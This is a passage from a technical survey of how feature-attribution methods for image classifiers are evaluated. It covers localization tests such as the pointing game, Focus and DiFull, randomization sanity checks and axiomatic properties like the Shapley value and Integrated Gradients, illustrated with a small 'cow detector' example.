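A method that ignores the model can also do well on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues included a control that always points to the centre of the image. This control scored 69.5% on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of everyday scenes, because the main object is often in the middle. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored lower, at 68.1%, on one of the networks.

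They also reported results for a harder subset of images, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. The centre control fell to 42.6% on this subset. The best method, contrastive excitation backprop, scored 85.1% on all images and 72.3% on the harder ones with GoogleNet, an image classifier. Its margin over the control grew from about 16 points to about 30. The harder images are more informative because guessing where objects usually appear in a picture helps less.

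Within this family, the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Excitation backprop passes a class score backwards through a network's positive weights, and the contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class". The contrastive version scored 85.1% at pointing, compared with 79.3% for the plain one. But when Zhang and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the contrastive version failed on 57.0% of them and the plain one on 38.7%. They explain that contrastive maps usually highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, which helps with pointing but makes the boxes less accurate.

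Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, found a similar effect in heart recordings. They trained a network to detect two kinds of premature heartbeat in recordings of about eight seconds, with every beat labeled. The abnormal beats served as the marked region. They tested 11 methods with the pointing game, an overlap score based on intersection over union, and a perturbation score that combines both removal orders.

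| Method | Pointing game | Overlap | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Random | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Suh and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is the best choice for these recordings. But it has a large lead only on the overlap score, which is higher when a heatmap covers a whole beat, as a coarse one easily does. The other two columns are little evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful than Integrated Gradients.

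### What people mark and what a model uses

All the localization tests so far assume that the model uses the region that people marked, but it may use the background instead, like the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that failed to recognize a cow on a beach and others that reported a "herd of sheep" in an empty green landscape. In the second case, an attribution that highlighted the landscape would be correct, but the image would contain no sheep to mark.

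Such comparisons assume that a model that predicts accurately also reasons in the intended way, according to an online catalogue of tests from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. But the pasture-only model correctly labels every photograph of a cow on pasture. Many researchers, including Suh and colleagues, test only images that the model classifies correctly and with high confidence. This prevents them from blaming the attribution method for a poor classifier, but it doesn't rule out an accurate classifier that relies on the background.

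Zhang and colleagues give two examples of how hard such results are to interpret. Their map for the word "father" fell mostly on a child, which they took as a sign that the classifier associates fathers with children. Another map fell on a faucet, which often appears with a sink, and they listed it as a failure. Both maps may be faithful, but a test that used boxes around the father and the sink would count both as misses.

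### Grids and mosaics

Researchers can avoid drawing boxes by building images whose evidence has a known location. In the grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, researchers arrange photographs of different classes in a grid, compute an attribution for one class, and measure the share of the positive attribution that falls in its cell. In a two-by-two grid, an attribution spread evenly over the image scores 0.25. The test needs only a class label for each photograph, and it doesn't matter whether the model uses an animal or the pasture around it, since both are in the same cell.

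Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, use a similar design. Their mosaics contain four photographs in random positions, two from the target class and two from other classes. If P(A) is the total positive attribution on area A, then

Focus = [P(target image 1) + P(target image 2)] / P(whole mosaic).

The chance score is 0.5, because the target class fills half of the mosaic. An attribution map that always highlights the centre should score no higher.

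Focus also drops when the model's weights are randomized. For 2,812 mosaics of cats and dogs, Grad-CAM's average Focus was 0.94 on a trained network and 0.49 on one with random weights. Randomizing only the top layer also reduced the score to about 0.5. A test with a fixed mask and a fixed box would give the same score for all these networks.

Arias-Duart and colleagues then compared six attribution methods on three network designs and four datasets. They ran LIME on only two of the datasets because it is slow. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

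| Method | Lowest average Focus | Highest average Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.58 |

They concluded that Grad-CAM and relevance propagation are reliable and that Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are close to random. Later work explains the low scores of Integrated Gradients differently.

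Grid tests drop the assumption about human marks but assume that the evidence for a class lies only in the cells of that class. The cow detector can violate this assumption. Suppose the left cell contains a cow on pasture, the right cell contains a horse on pasture, and the detector takes the maximum over the cow and the two pastures. Any of the three is enough for an output of 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The left cell then gets 2/3 of the attribution, and the test penalizes the Shapley attribution for correctly crediting the second pasture, while the object mask again scores 1. Arias-Duart and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that Focus underestimates how reliable an attribution is.

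Arras and colleagues also question whether attributions for different classes should differ as much as these tests require. A network trained to name the main object in a photograph detects useful features for all classes at once and separates the classes only in its output layer. Similar heatmaps for different classes may therefore accurately reflect what the network does. On this view, it is fair to test whether one object can be selected among several only if the network was trained on such a task.

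### DiFull: cells that cannot affect the output

Rao and colleagues removed the assumption about evidence by changing the network. An ordinary convolutional classifier scans the entire grid and combines the results into one score per class, so any cell can influence any class. In their test, DiFull (short for "fully disconnected"), each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the final classifier. The score for the top-left photograph therefore depends only on the top-left cell.

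Any attribution outside that cell is wrong by construction. Covering the other cells with black patches would not guarantee this. In the grid with two pastures, disconnecting the right cell makes its pasture a null feature. The Shapley attribution becomes 0.5 for the cow, 0.5 for the left pasture and 0 for the right one, so its score rises from 2/3 to 1.

The top-left and bottom-right photographs in each grid have the same class, but only one affects the score. A method that highlights everything typical of the class will wrongly highlight both.

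The original study tested 11 methods on two networks. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, added relevance propagation and extended the work to seven networks. They computed 2,000 attributions per method for each test, using only photographs the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Scoring is the same as in the grid pointing game, and chance is again 0.25.

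Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and Integrated Gradients at the input pixels. Grad-CAM therefore has to explain only the last few steps of the computation, which is much easier than explaining all of it. To compare the methods more fairly, one study applied each of them at several depths.

| Method and layer | Grid pointing game | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, input | near chance | near perfect |
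| Integrated Gradients, last layer | about as good as Grad-CAM | near perfect |
| Grad-CAM, input | very poor | very poor |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | good | worse, because it highlights both copies of the class |
| Occlusion, input | weaker than at later layers | near perfect |
| RISE, input | poor | poor |

Most of the gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients disappears when both are applied at the same layer. The Focus scores came from running Grad-CAM at the last layer and Integrated Gradients at the input, so they show that the usual way of running Grad-CAM gives maps that separate classes better, but not that one method is better than the other.

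The DiFull results follow from how the methods work. The gradient at a disconnected pixel is exactly zero, and covering that pixel doesn't change the output, so gradient-based methods and occlusion pass almost automatically. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions before weighting each pattern map, which loses the information about which cell matters. The importance of this error depends on the network. Many ordinary networks average their last pattern maps over all positions, so the gradient is already the same everywhere and Grad-CAM loses nothing. Rao and colleagues suggest that the error matters most for models that learn to rely on a fixed part of the image.

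They also found that blurring Integrated Gradients attributions computed at the input greatly improved their score in the grid pointing game. On VGG19, the most strongly blurred version beat Grad-CAM at the last layer. With a somewhat weaker blur, the rank correlation between the two methods' scores on individual grids rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19, but only from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet152.

A likely reason is that these scores ignore negative values. Suppose two pixels in the target cell have attributions of 3 and −1, and two in another cell have 3 and −3. If we count only positive values, the target cell has 3 out of 6, or 0.5, which looks like chance. If we average within each cell first, the negative values count too, so the cells get 1 and 0, and the target cell's share is 1.

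*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) addresses this by counting negative attribution as correct when it falls on images of other classes. One of its scores, accuracy, is the share of all attribution, positive and negative, that is correct. In this example it is 0.6, since 6 of the 10 units are correct. The change helps only with methods that produce negative values, and Grad-CAM produces none.

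Relevance propagation scored well at every layer, but Rao and colleagues found that its results depended heavily on a setting that controls how much extra weight positive contributions get, and that low values gave poor localization. They also built a second network that computes exactly the same outputs as the DiFull network but has an extra layer. Two neurons in that layer collect the signals from the disconnected cells with opposite signs, so the signals cancel. One common version of relevance propagation follows only positive contributions, so it misses the cancellation and assigns nearly all the attribution to cells that have no effect. A good DiFull score for this method therefore holds only for one way of building the network.

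DiFull cannot measure how a method distributes attribution within the correct cell, so Rao and colleagues treat a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a good method. The object mask, for example, lies entirely inside the correct cell, so it gets a perfect score even if the model uses only the pasture.

### Whether a composed image is still ordinary

Supporters of mosaics argue that these images stay in distribution because every cell is an unaltered photograph. Arias-Duart and colleagues keep the photographs at the size the networks trained on and say that only the borders between cells are unfamiliar. Adding these borders is a much milder change than blacking out half an image. But the whole mosaic has four times the area of a training image and usually shows several unrelated scenes, while most of these networks trained on photographs with one main subject.

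In their own results, Grad-CAM tended to get a higher Focus score when the two target photographs were next to each other, especially in the top row. This may be partly because attribution that spills over a border doesn't lower the score when the neighbouring cell is also a target. They randomized the positions to average out the effect.

DiFull avoids the borders by processing each photograph separately, but this changes the network from the one used in practice. Rao and colleagues therefore also tested a version called DiPart, which keeps a separate classifier for each cell but lets the convolutional layers scan the entire grid, and they got similar results. The original argument for localization tests was that they use the same model and the same kind of input as in normal use, but mosaics partly change the input and DiFull partly changes the model.

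### Uses for human marks

Human marks don't show what a model uses, but this is an objection only to claims about faithfulness. Some researchers explicitly use localization scores to measure plausibility. The insulator study used top-k intersection to look for a combination of network and propagation rule that gave explanations people could understand. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) describes rank accuracy on liver scans as a proxy for agreement with a human explanation.

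Localization scores can also help debug a model. Arias-Duart and colleagues looked for pairs of classes with a low Focus score and had a person examine the maps. In mosaics of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM sometimes attributed "peacock" to the iguana's head, mostly to a round plate on its cheek that resembles the eyespots on peacock feathers. One such mosaic scored 0.49, while another in which the plate was hardly visible scored 0.82. In other mosaics, the network found little evidence for "classroom" in photographs without tables. Arias-Duart and colleagues suggest adding training images that break these associations, such as peacocks with no visible eyespots.

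Used this way, a low score is evidence about the model only if the attribution method is already trustworthy. Arias-Duart and colleagues chose Grad-CAM for this work partly because of its high Focus scores, which makes the reasoning somewhat circular. A perturbation would provide a separate check. If covering the iguana's cheek lowers the model's score for "peacock", the diagnosis is probably right.

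Recent papers apply the same measures to concepts, such as "wheel" or "striped", that researchers look for inside a network. *Probing the Probes* (2025) tests concept detectors by measuring the share of positive attribution that falls inside a human outline of the concept. *CFM* (2026) compares its concept maps with segments that people marked. Human marks are better suited to testing concept detectors than to testing attributions for a classifier, because a wheel detector is supposed to respond to what people call wheels, whereas a cow classifier may have learned to respond to something other than cows. But the type of detector that scored highest in *Probing the Probes* was trained on outlines like those used in the test, which partly explains its lead.

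## The randomization family: scramble the model and see whether the attribution changes

The fixed mask gets a perfect localization score for the cow detector because it marks the cow whatever the model does. Randomization tests can detect such a method by replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers, or training the model on wrong labels, and then computing the attribution again. If the attribution stays the same, it cannot be explaining what the model learned.

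*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) motivates the tests by comparing heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that traces outlines in an image without using a model or training data. Some popular heatmaps look much like that output. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a heatmap may think it shows why the network classified the image as a bird, although an edge detector would draw the same outline regardless of the network.

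### Random weights and random labels

The weight test compares the attributions for a trained network with those for a copy with random weights, using the same input. Adebayo and colleagues randomized either the whole network or a single layer at a time. They also used cascading randomization, which randomizes layers cumulatively from the output towards the input.

The label test trains a new copy of the network on data with shuffled labels. The new network can only memorize the labels, because they no longer have anything to do with the images. Adebayo and colleagues trained each copy to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled data, but its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They give the example of randomly assigning diagnoses to CT scans. If the attribution stays the same after the shuffle, it was not explaining how scans relate to correct diagnoses.

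Both tests need a measure of how similar two attributions are, and the original study used four:

- the rank correlation, which compares the order of the features;
- the rank correlation of absolute values, which ignores whether a feature counts for or against the class;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch;
- the correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which compares the edges in the two heatmaps.

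Each is 1 for identical attributions and close to 0 for unrelated ones, so a low value is good.

Suppose we redraw the cow detector's weights (1, 1, 0) as (0.2, 0.9, 0.7). The pasture now adds 0.9 if it comes before the cow and 0.7 if it comes after, for an average of 0.8. The cow adds 0.2 or nothing, for an average of 0.1, and the sky always adds 0.7.

| Attribution | Trained weights | Random weights | Rank correlation |
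|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.7) | 0 |
| Fixed mask | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |

The Shapley attribution passes and the mask fails, but the result depends on the random draw. With the weights (0.6, 0.9, 0.1), the Shapley attribution is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and its rank correlation with the original is 0.87. The correlation is high because the random model happens to resemble the trained one, not because the attribution is flawed. Such coincidences are much less likely with thousands of pixels, but repeating the test with several draws is still sensible.

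### The methods that failed

Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose weights they randomized in 17 steps, and on smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation output by the Grad-CAM heatmap.

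The results for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. Its rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the other three measures stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps. This happens because the method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. For a digit on a black background, with a black baseline, that difference is zero outside the digit, so the digit's shape remains visible even when the gradient changes. Whether Grad-CAM passed also depended on the measure, because its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed about as high as that of the two methods that failed.

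Part of the case against Guided Backpropagation came from a programming error. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the method's heatmaps identical even after the early layers were randomized. With correct code, the heatmaps still did not change when the last layer was randomized, which is a serious failure because that layer decides which class the network predicts.

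### Changing the class instead of the weights

Sixt and colleagues also used the random logit test, which leaves the network intact. A logit is a network's raw score for one class. The test computes one attribution for the correct class and another for a randomly chosen class, using the same image. The two should differ because they are supposed to explain different scores.

Suppose the cow detector has a second output, "bird", which equals x₃, the sky. The Shapley attribution for "bird" is (0, 0, 1), and its rank correlation with the attribution for "cow" is −1. The fixed mask is the same for both classes, so it fails again.

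In the experiments, the SSIM between the two heatmaps was very close to 1 for one group of methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. Under a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were nearly identical. The first group also failed cascading randomization. It included Guided Backpropagation, excitation backprop and several versions of relevance propagation, all of which pass a score back through the network by rules that differ from those for the gradient. The only method of this kind tested that passed was DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline input.

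The test is less reliable when two classes depend on the same features, because similar attributions may then be correct. Trędowicz and colleagues use the runner-up class in one comparison and a random class in another. The runner-up is the harder test, but it is also more likely to share real evidence with the predicted class.

### Why some heatmaps barely change

Several of the failing methods pass back only positive contributions, and Sixt and colleagues proved that this gradually erases the information about the class. Each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices turns any starting scores into the same pattern, up to an overall scale.

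A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its score to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. Class A starts with the scores (1, 0) and class B with (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 5 | (0.5002, 0.4998) | (0.4998, 0.5002) |

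After five layers, the attribution barely depends on which class it started from. Negative contributions can prevent this collapse, which is why DeepLIFT avoids it. Sixt and colleagues found that the contrastive version of excitation backprop, which did well in the pointing game, is more sensitive to the class but still collapses in the layers below.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a more general account that also covers Guided Backpropagation. They prove that in a random network with one very wide hidden layer, these methods approximately return the input image. This would explain why the heatmaps look sensible to people and why random weights hardly affect them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps represent the input information the network uses in its decision. That information may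 be useful, but an attribution is supposed to give each feature's contribution to one output, which is a different quantity.

### When the task hides the difference

Attributions for a trained network and a random one may also be similar because of the images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good attribution for either network could highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, call this confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests, so a researcher who uses only one natural task cannot tell whether the method or the task made the attributions similar.

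They therefore built tasks in which only part of the image determines the right answer. In one, the images were digits with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. In a second task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant part for the trained networks and gave visibly different heatmaps for random ones, so Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks despite failing in 2018.

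The evidence is mainly example heatmaps for two methods, and it doesn't contradict the findings about the last layer, because Guided Backpropagation can respond to what the early layers have learned and still ignore the layers that choose between classes. The experiments do show that a failure on digits or single-object photographs doesn't prove that a method ignores the model altogether. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both methods pass once the task is chosen carefully, the test may be too weak to help choose between them.

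### Noise that passes and structure that survives

Guided Backpropagation and relevance propagation do poorly on randomization tests but beat the gradient when researchers cover the highest-ranked parts of the image. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this on three ImageNet classifiers. In looking for the cause, the researchers found problems with both the similarity measures and the order of randomization.

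SSIM includes the term

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two heatmaps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the term is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that returns fresh random numbers every time achieves this without using the model. The same happens with rank correlation in the cow detector, where fresh random numbers score 0 on average, exactly like the Shapley attribution. Gradients in deep networks are themselves noisy, so the test favours them for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

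A random control reveals this only if the researcher draws a new one for each model. Trędowicz and colleagues use the same random map in every comparison, so it fails just as a fixed mask does.

The order of randomization matters because cascading from the output leaves the trained lower layers in place at first. We can write the cow detector as two layers. The lower layer computes max(x₁, x₂), which drops the sky, and the upper layer multiplies the result by 1. If we randomize only the upper weight, to 0.4, say, the Shapley attribution becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0). Its rank correlation with the original is 1, the worst possible score on this test, although the attribution is as good as before. The sky still cannot affect the output, so its correct attribution is still zero.

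Binder and colleagues describe two further reasons why real networks keep some of their structure after randomization. First, many networks have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, so a faithful attribution should not have changed much either. Second, they proved that strongly active neurons tend to dominate the next layer even when its weights are random. If one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of making a larger positive contribution.

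They accept that an attribution should respond to the model's weights. But they object to ranking methods by the size of that response, because a faithful attribution should change only as much as the model's behaviour does, and adding noise can always produce a larger change.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), deals with the noise by averaging the attributions for many copies of the input, each with small random disturbances, before comparing the trained and random models. They recommend 50 copies, beyond which the results change little.

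On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, two ImageNet classifiers, averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look considerably worse but hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. Part of the gradient's earlier advantage therefore came from noise. But noise explains only a small part of the differences between methods, because the largest gap in SSIM shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging also changes what the test evaluates, since people who use the gradient normally see the noisy version.

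Efficient MPRT avoids both the similarity measure and the order of layers. It randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the attribution becomes:

score = [ξ(a′) − ξ(a)] / ξ(a).

Here a is the attribution for the trained model, a′ is the one for the random model, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of an attribution's values: ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. The reasoning is that a random model's output carries less information, so a faithful attribution should be more disordered for the random model, and a higher score is therefore better.

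This replaces one assumption with another, because an attribution can change completely without becoming more disordered. The score also depends on the number of bins. In the cow detector, if the bins divide the range of each attribution equally, the Shapley attribution scores 0 with three bins, the same as the fixed mask, and 0.73 with ten. The problem is worse with three features than it would be for an image, but Hedström and colleagues also say that the number of bins may need adjusting to the task.

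When Efficient MPRT was used to rank ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset, no method came first on all four. Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. Random attributions ranked lower than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of relevance propagation ranked even lower.

They also checked how reliable the tests were. A reliable test should give stable results under minor disturbances and different results under severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, Efficient MPRT averaged 0.65 across the 16 settings, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and the original 0.61. One of the repaired versions came first in every setting, but the margins were often small, and none of the three tests came close to 1.

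### Newer models, and measures that disagree

Papers from 2026 still use the tests widely, and several show how much the similarity measure matters. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a medical image classifier that produces its own heatmaps. After full randomization, two measures of how similar the old and new heatmaps were disagreed. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, while their highest-ranked 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. Cosine similarity tends to be high for smooth heatmaps with no negative values. Even in the cow detector, it is 0.60 for the two Shapley attributions whose rank correlation is 0.

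In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the measures differed in the opposite direction. After the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, heatmaps from a method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99 with the originals, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. Anyone using only SSIM would have concluded that the heatmaps changed substantially.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) separates the heatmap from the calculation that produces it. For methods that pass scores back through a network, it measures how much the routes of those scores differ between two networks, from 0 for identical routes to 1 for no shared routes. Under cascading randomization, this distance rose to about the level found between two entirely random networks. Yet on a vision transformer, the heatmap from one form of relevance propagation still had a rank correlation of 0.454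 (ignoring sign) with the original, which means much of the picture remained even though the calculation had changed. The paper accepts that the heatmap still fails the test, which is the right conclusion for anyone who sees only the heatmap.

Two studies adapt these tests to weather forecasting models. One of them, *GeoXplain* (2026), randomized the Aurora model step by step from output to input, and repeated the full randomization with five random draws on three cases. Once the whole model was random, the heatmaps from all four attribution methods became almost flat. This is good evidence that the methods depend on what Aurora learned, but it gives no reason to prefer one of them over the others.

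*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a forecasting model similar to Google DeepMind's GraphCast. It compares the attributions for the trained and random models with each other and each with the input. If both attributions closely follow the input, that could explain why they resemble each other.

### What a pass is worth

Randomization tests equate importance with dependence on what the model learned. They need no pseudo-ground truth because they don't specify which features should rank high. For the same reason, they cannot detect an attribution that depends on the model in the wrong way. Suppose a method returns 1 minus the Shapley value for each feature of the cow detector. It returns (0.5, 0.5, 1) for the trained weights, giving the most credit to the sky, a null feature, and (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) for the random weights. The rank correlation between the two is 0, so this method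 passes with the same score as the Shapley attribution.

Passing is therefore necessary for a faithful attribution but not sufficient, as Sarpong and Commey and *GeoXplain* both state.

Randomizing the model leaves the input unaltered, and therefore in distribution, but makes the model unusual. Binder and colleagues point out that a network with random weights is implausible given its training data, and they question what practical property of a well-trained network the comparison measures. The label test is less open to this objection because its second network is trained in the ordinary way, although that network has only memorized its examples. The random logit test avoids the problem by keeping both the input and the trained network.

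Adebayo and colleagues intended the tests as checks to run before using a method, and as a way to rule it out for tasks such as debugging a model. That requires a pass-or-fail result, but many papers report the similarity as a score and count lower values as better. If any change counts as a pass, every method that Hedström and colleagues tested passes, including Guided Backpropagation. If a larger change is always better, random numbers beat most real methods. A stricter pass-or-fail test needs a threshold between these extremes, and the right one depends on how much the model's own behaviour changed, which differs between networks and between layers.

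## The axiomatic family: state the properties a good attribution must have

A method that returns 1 minus the Shapley value passes the randomization test on the cow detector, even though it gives the most credit to the sky. The simplest way to rule it out is to require that a null feature gets zero. In an axiomatic test, researchers write down properties like this one that any good attribution should have, called axioms. They then either prove from a method's formula that it has them or find a counterexample.

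Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned to axioms because, when an attribution did badly in an experiment, they couldn't tell whether the altered inputs, the model or the attribution method was at fault. A proof needs no data or removal rule, and it covers every model and input that meet its assumptions. Sarpong and Commey note that a proven result stays true regardless of later benchmarks. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, also favour proofs, because no experimental test of faithfulness is widely accepted as objective and different tests often lead to different conclusions.

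### Six axioms

Let f be the model, x the input, x′ the baseline and aᵢ the attribution of feature i. Six axioms come up most often:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the change in output, so Σᵢ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).
- Sensitivity: if x and x′ differ only in feature i, and f(x) ≠ f(x′), then aᵢ ≠ 0.
- Null feature: if changing feature i never changes the output, whatever the other features are, then aᵢ = 0.
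- Symmetry: if swapping features i and j never changes the output, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, then aᵢ = aⱼ.
- Linearity: the attribution for the combined model αf + βg is α times the attribution for f plus β times the attribution for g.
- Implementation invariance: if two networks give the same output for every input, they get the same attributions.

The gradient fails the sensitivity axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises until x = 1 and then stays flat. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Completeness prevents this failure, provided that features with the same value in the input and the baseline get zero attribution.

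Implementation invariance matters because training can produce different weights that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate it. Both methods replace gradients with differences over larger steps. The chain rule makes an ordinary gradient independent of the intermediate calculations, but these differences don't obey that rule. For example, relevance propagation gave different attributions for the network that Rao and colleagues rebuilt with an extra layer, although its outputs were the same.

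### The axioms applied to the cow detector

In the cow detector, the output rises from 0 to 1, the sky is a null feature, and the cow and the pasture are interchangeable. We can check four attributions against three of the axioms.

| Attribution | Completeness | Null feature | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley (0.5, 0.5, 0) | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed mask (1, 0, 0) | yes | yes | no |
| Occlusion (0, 0, 0) | no | yes | yes |
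| All credit to the sky (0, 0, 1) | yes | no | yes |

The null-feature axiom sets the third number to 0, symmetry makes the first two equal, and completeness makes them add up to 1, so only the Shapley attribution satisfies all three axioms.

The mask satisfies two axioms here only by luck, because an axiom must hold for every model. With weights (0, 1, 0), the cow is a null feature, but the mask still gives it 1. With weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), the output rises by 0.5, but the mask still adds up to 1. As a method, the mask therefore violates all three axioms.

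### Why the Shapley value is unique

Symmetry no longer determines the answer when the features have different weights, and linearity has to do the rest. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule satisfies completeness, symmetry, the null-feature axiom and linearity. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, and d is the number of features, that rule is

aᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

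where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain feature i. The fraction is the share of the d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i, so this is the same average over orders as before.

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof. Any v that is 0 for the empty set is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which equals 1 if every member of a particular group is present and 0 otherwise. The axioms determine how that 1 is divided among the features. Features outside the group are null and get 0, and the members are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. By linearity, a feature's attribution for v is the weighted sum of its shares in the simple games.

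For example, the cow detector with the random weights (0.2, 0.9, 0.7) outputs 0.2 if the cow is present, plus 0.9 if the pasture is, plus 0.7 if the sky is, minus 0.2 if both the cow and the pasture are. Splitting the −0.2 equally between the cow and the pasture gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.7), the same values as averaging over the six orders.

The theorem takes v as given, so researchers must still choose what an absent feature is.

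### Integrated Gradients and the repairs to its proofs

The formula for Integrated Gradients is

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Sundararajan and colleagues described integrated gradients as one of many path methods, which add up the gradient along a route from the baseline to the input. They argued that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the null-feature axiom together, and that only the straight route also satisfies symmetry.

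Both arguments had gaps. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) constructed a rule for two features that follows a straight path when the features equal each other at both the start and the end, and generally a curved path otherwise. Symmetry only restricts the first case, so this rule satisfies the axiom without being Integrated Gradients. They admit that the example is artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines.

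Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, working with a colleague, had earlier found counterexamples to the claim about path methods, which they cite in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). The corrected claim needs an extra axiom, that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as features move from baseline to input. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and the null-feature axiom are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never turn back. Among methods that use a single path of this kind, Integrated Gradients is the only one that satisfies symmetry and is unaffected by a change in a feature's units. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also derive Integrated Gradients from several other sets of axioms.

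The Shapley value is also an average of this kind, over d! routes that switch on one feature at a time. The axioms it shares with Integrated Gradients are therefore no basis for choosing between the two methods, although their attributions can differ a lot. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros, where Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to feature 1 and the Shapley value splits it equally between the two features. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

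The same thing happens in the cow detector if we vary the strength of the pasture.

| Pasture | Integrated Gradients | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.55, 0.45, 0) |
| 1 | undefined | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1.1 | (0, 1.1, 0) | (0.5, 0.6, 0) |

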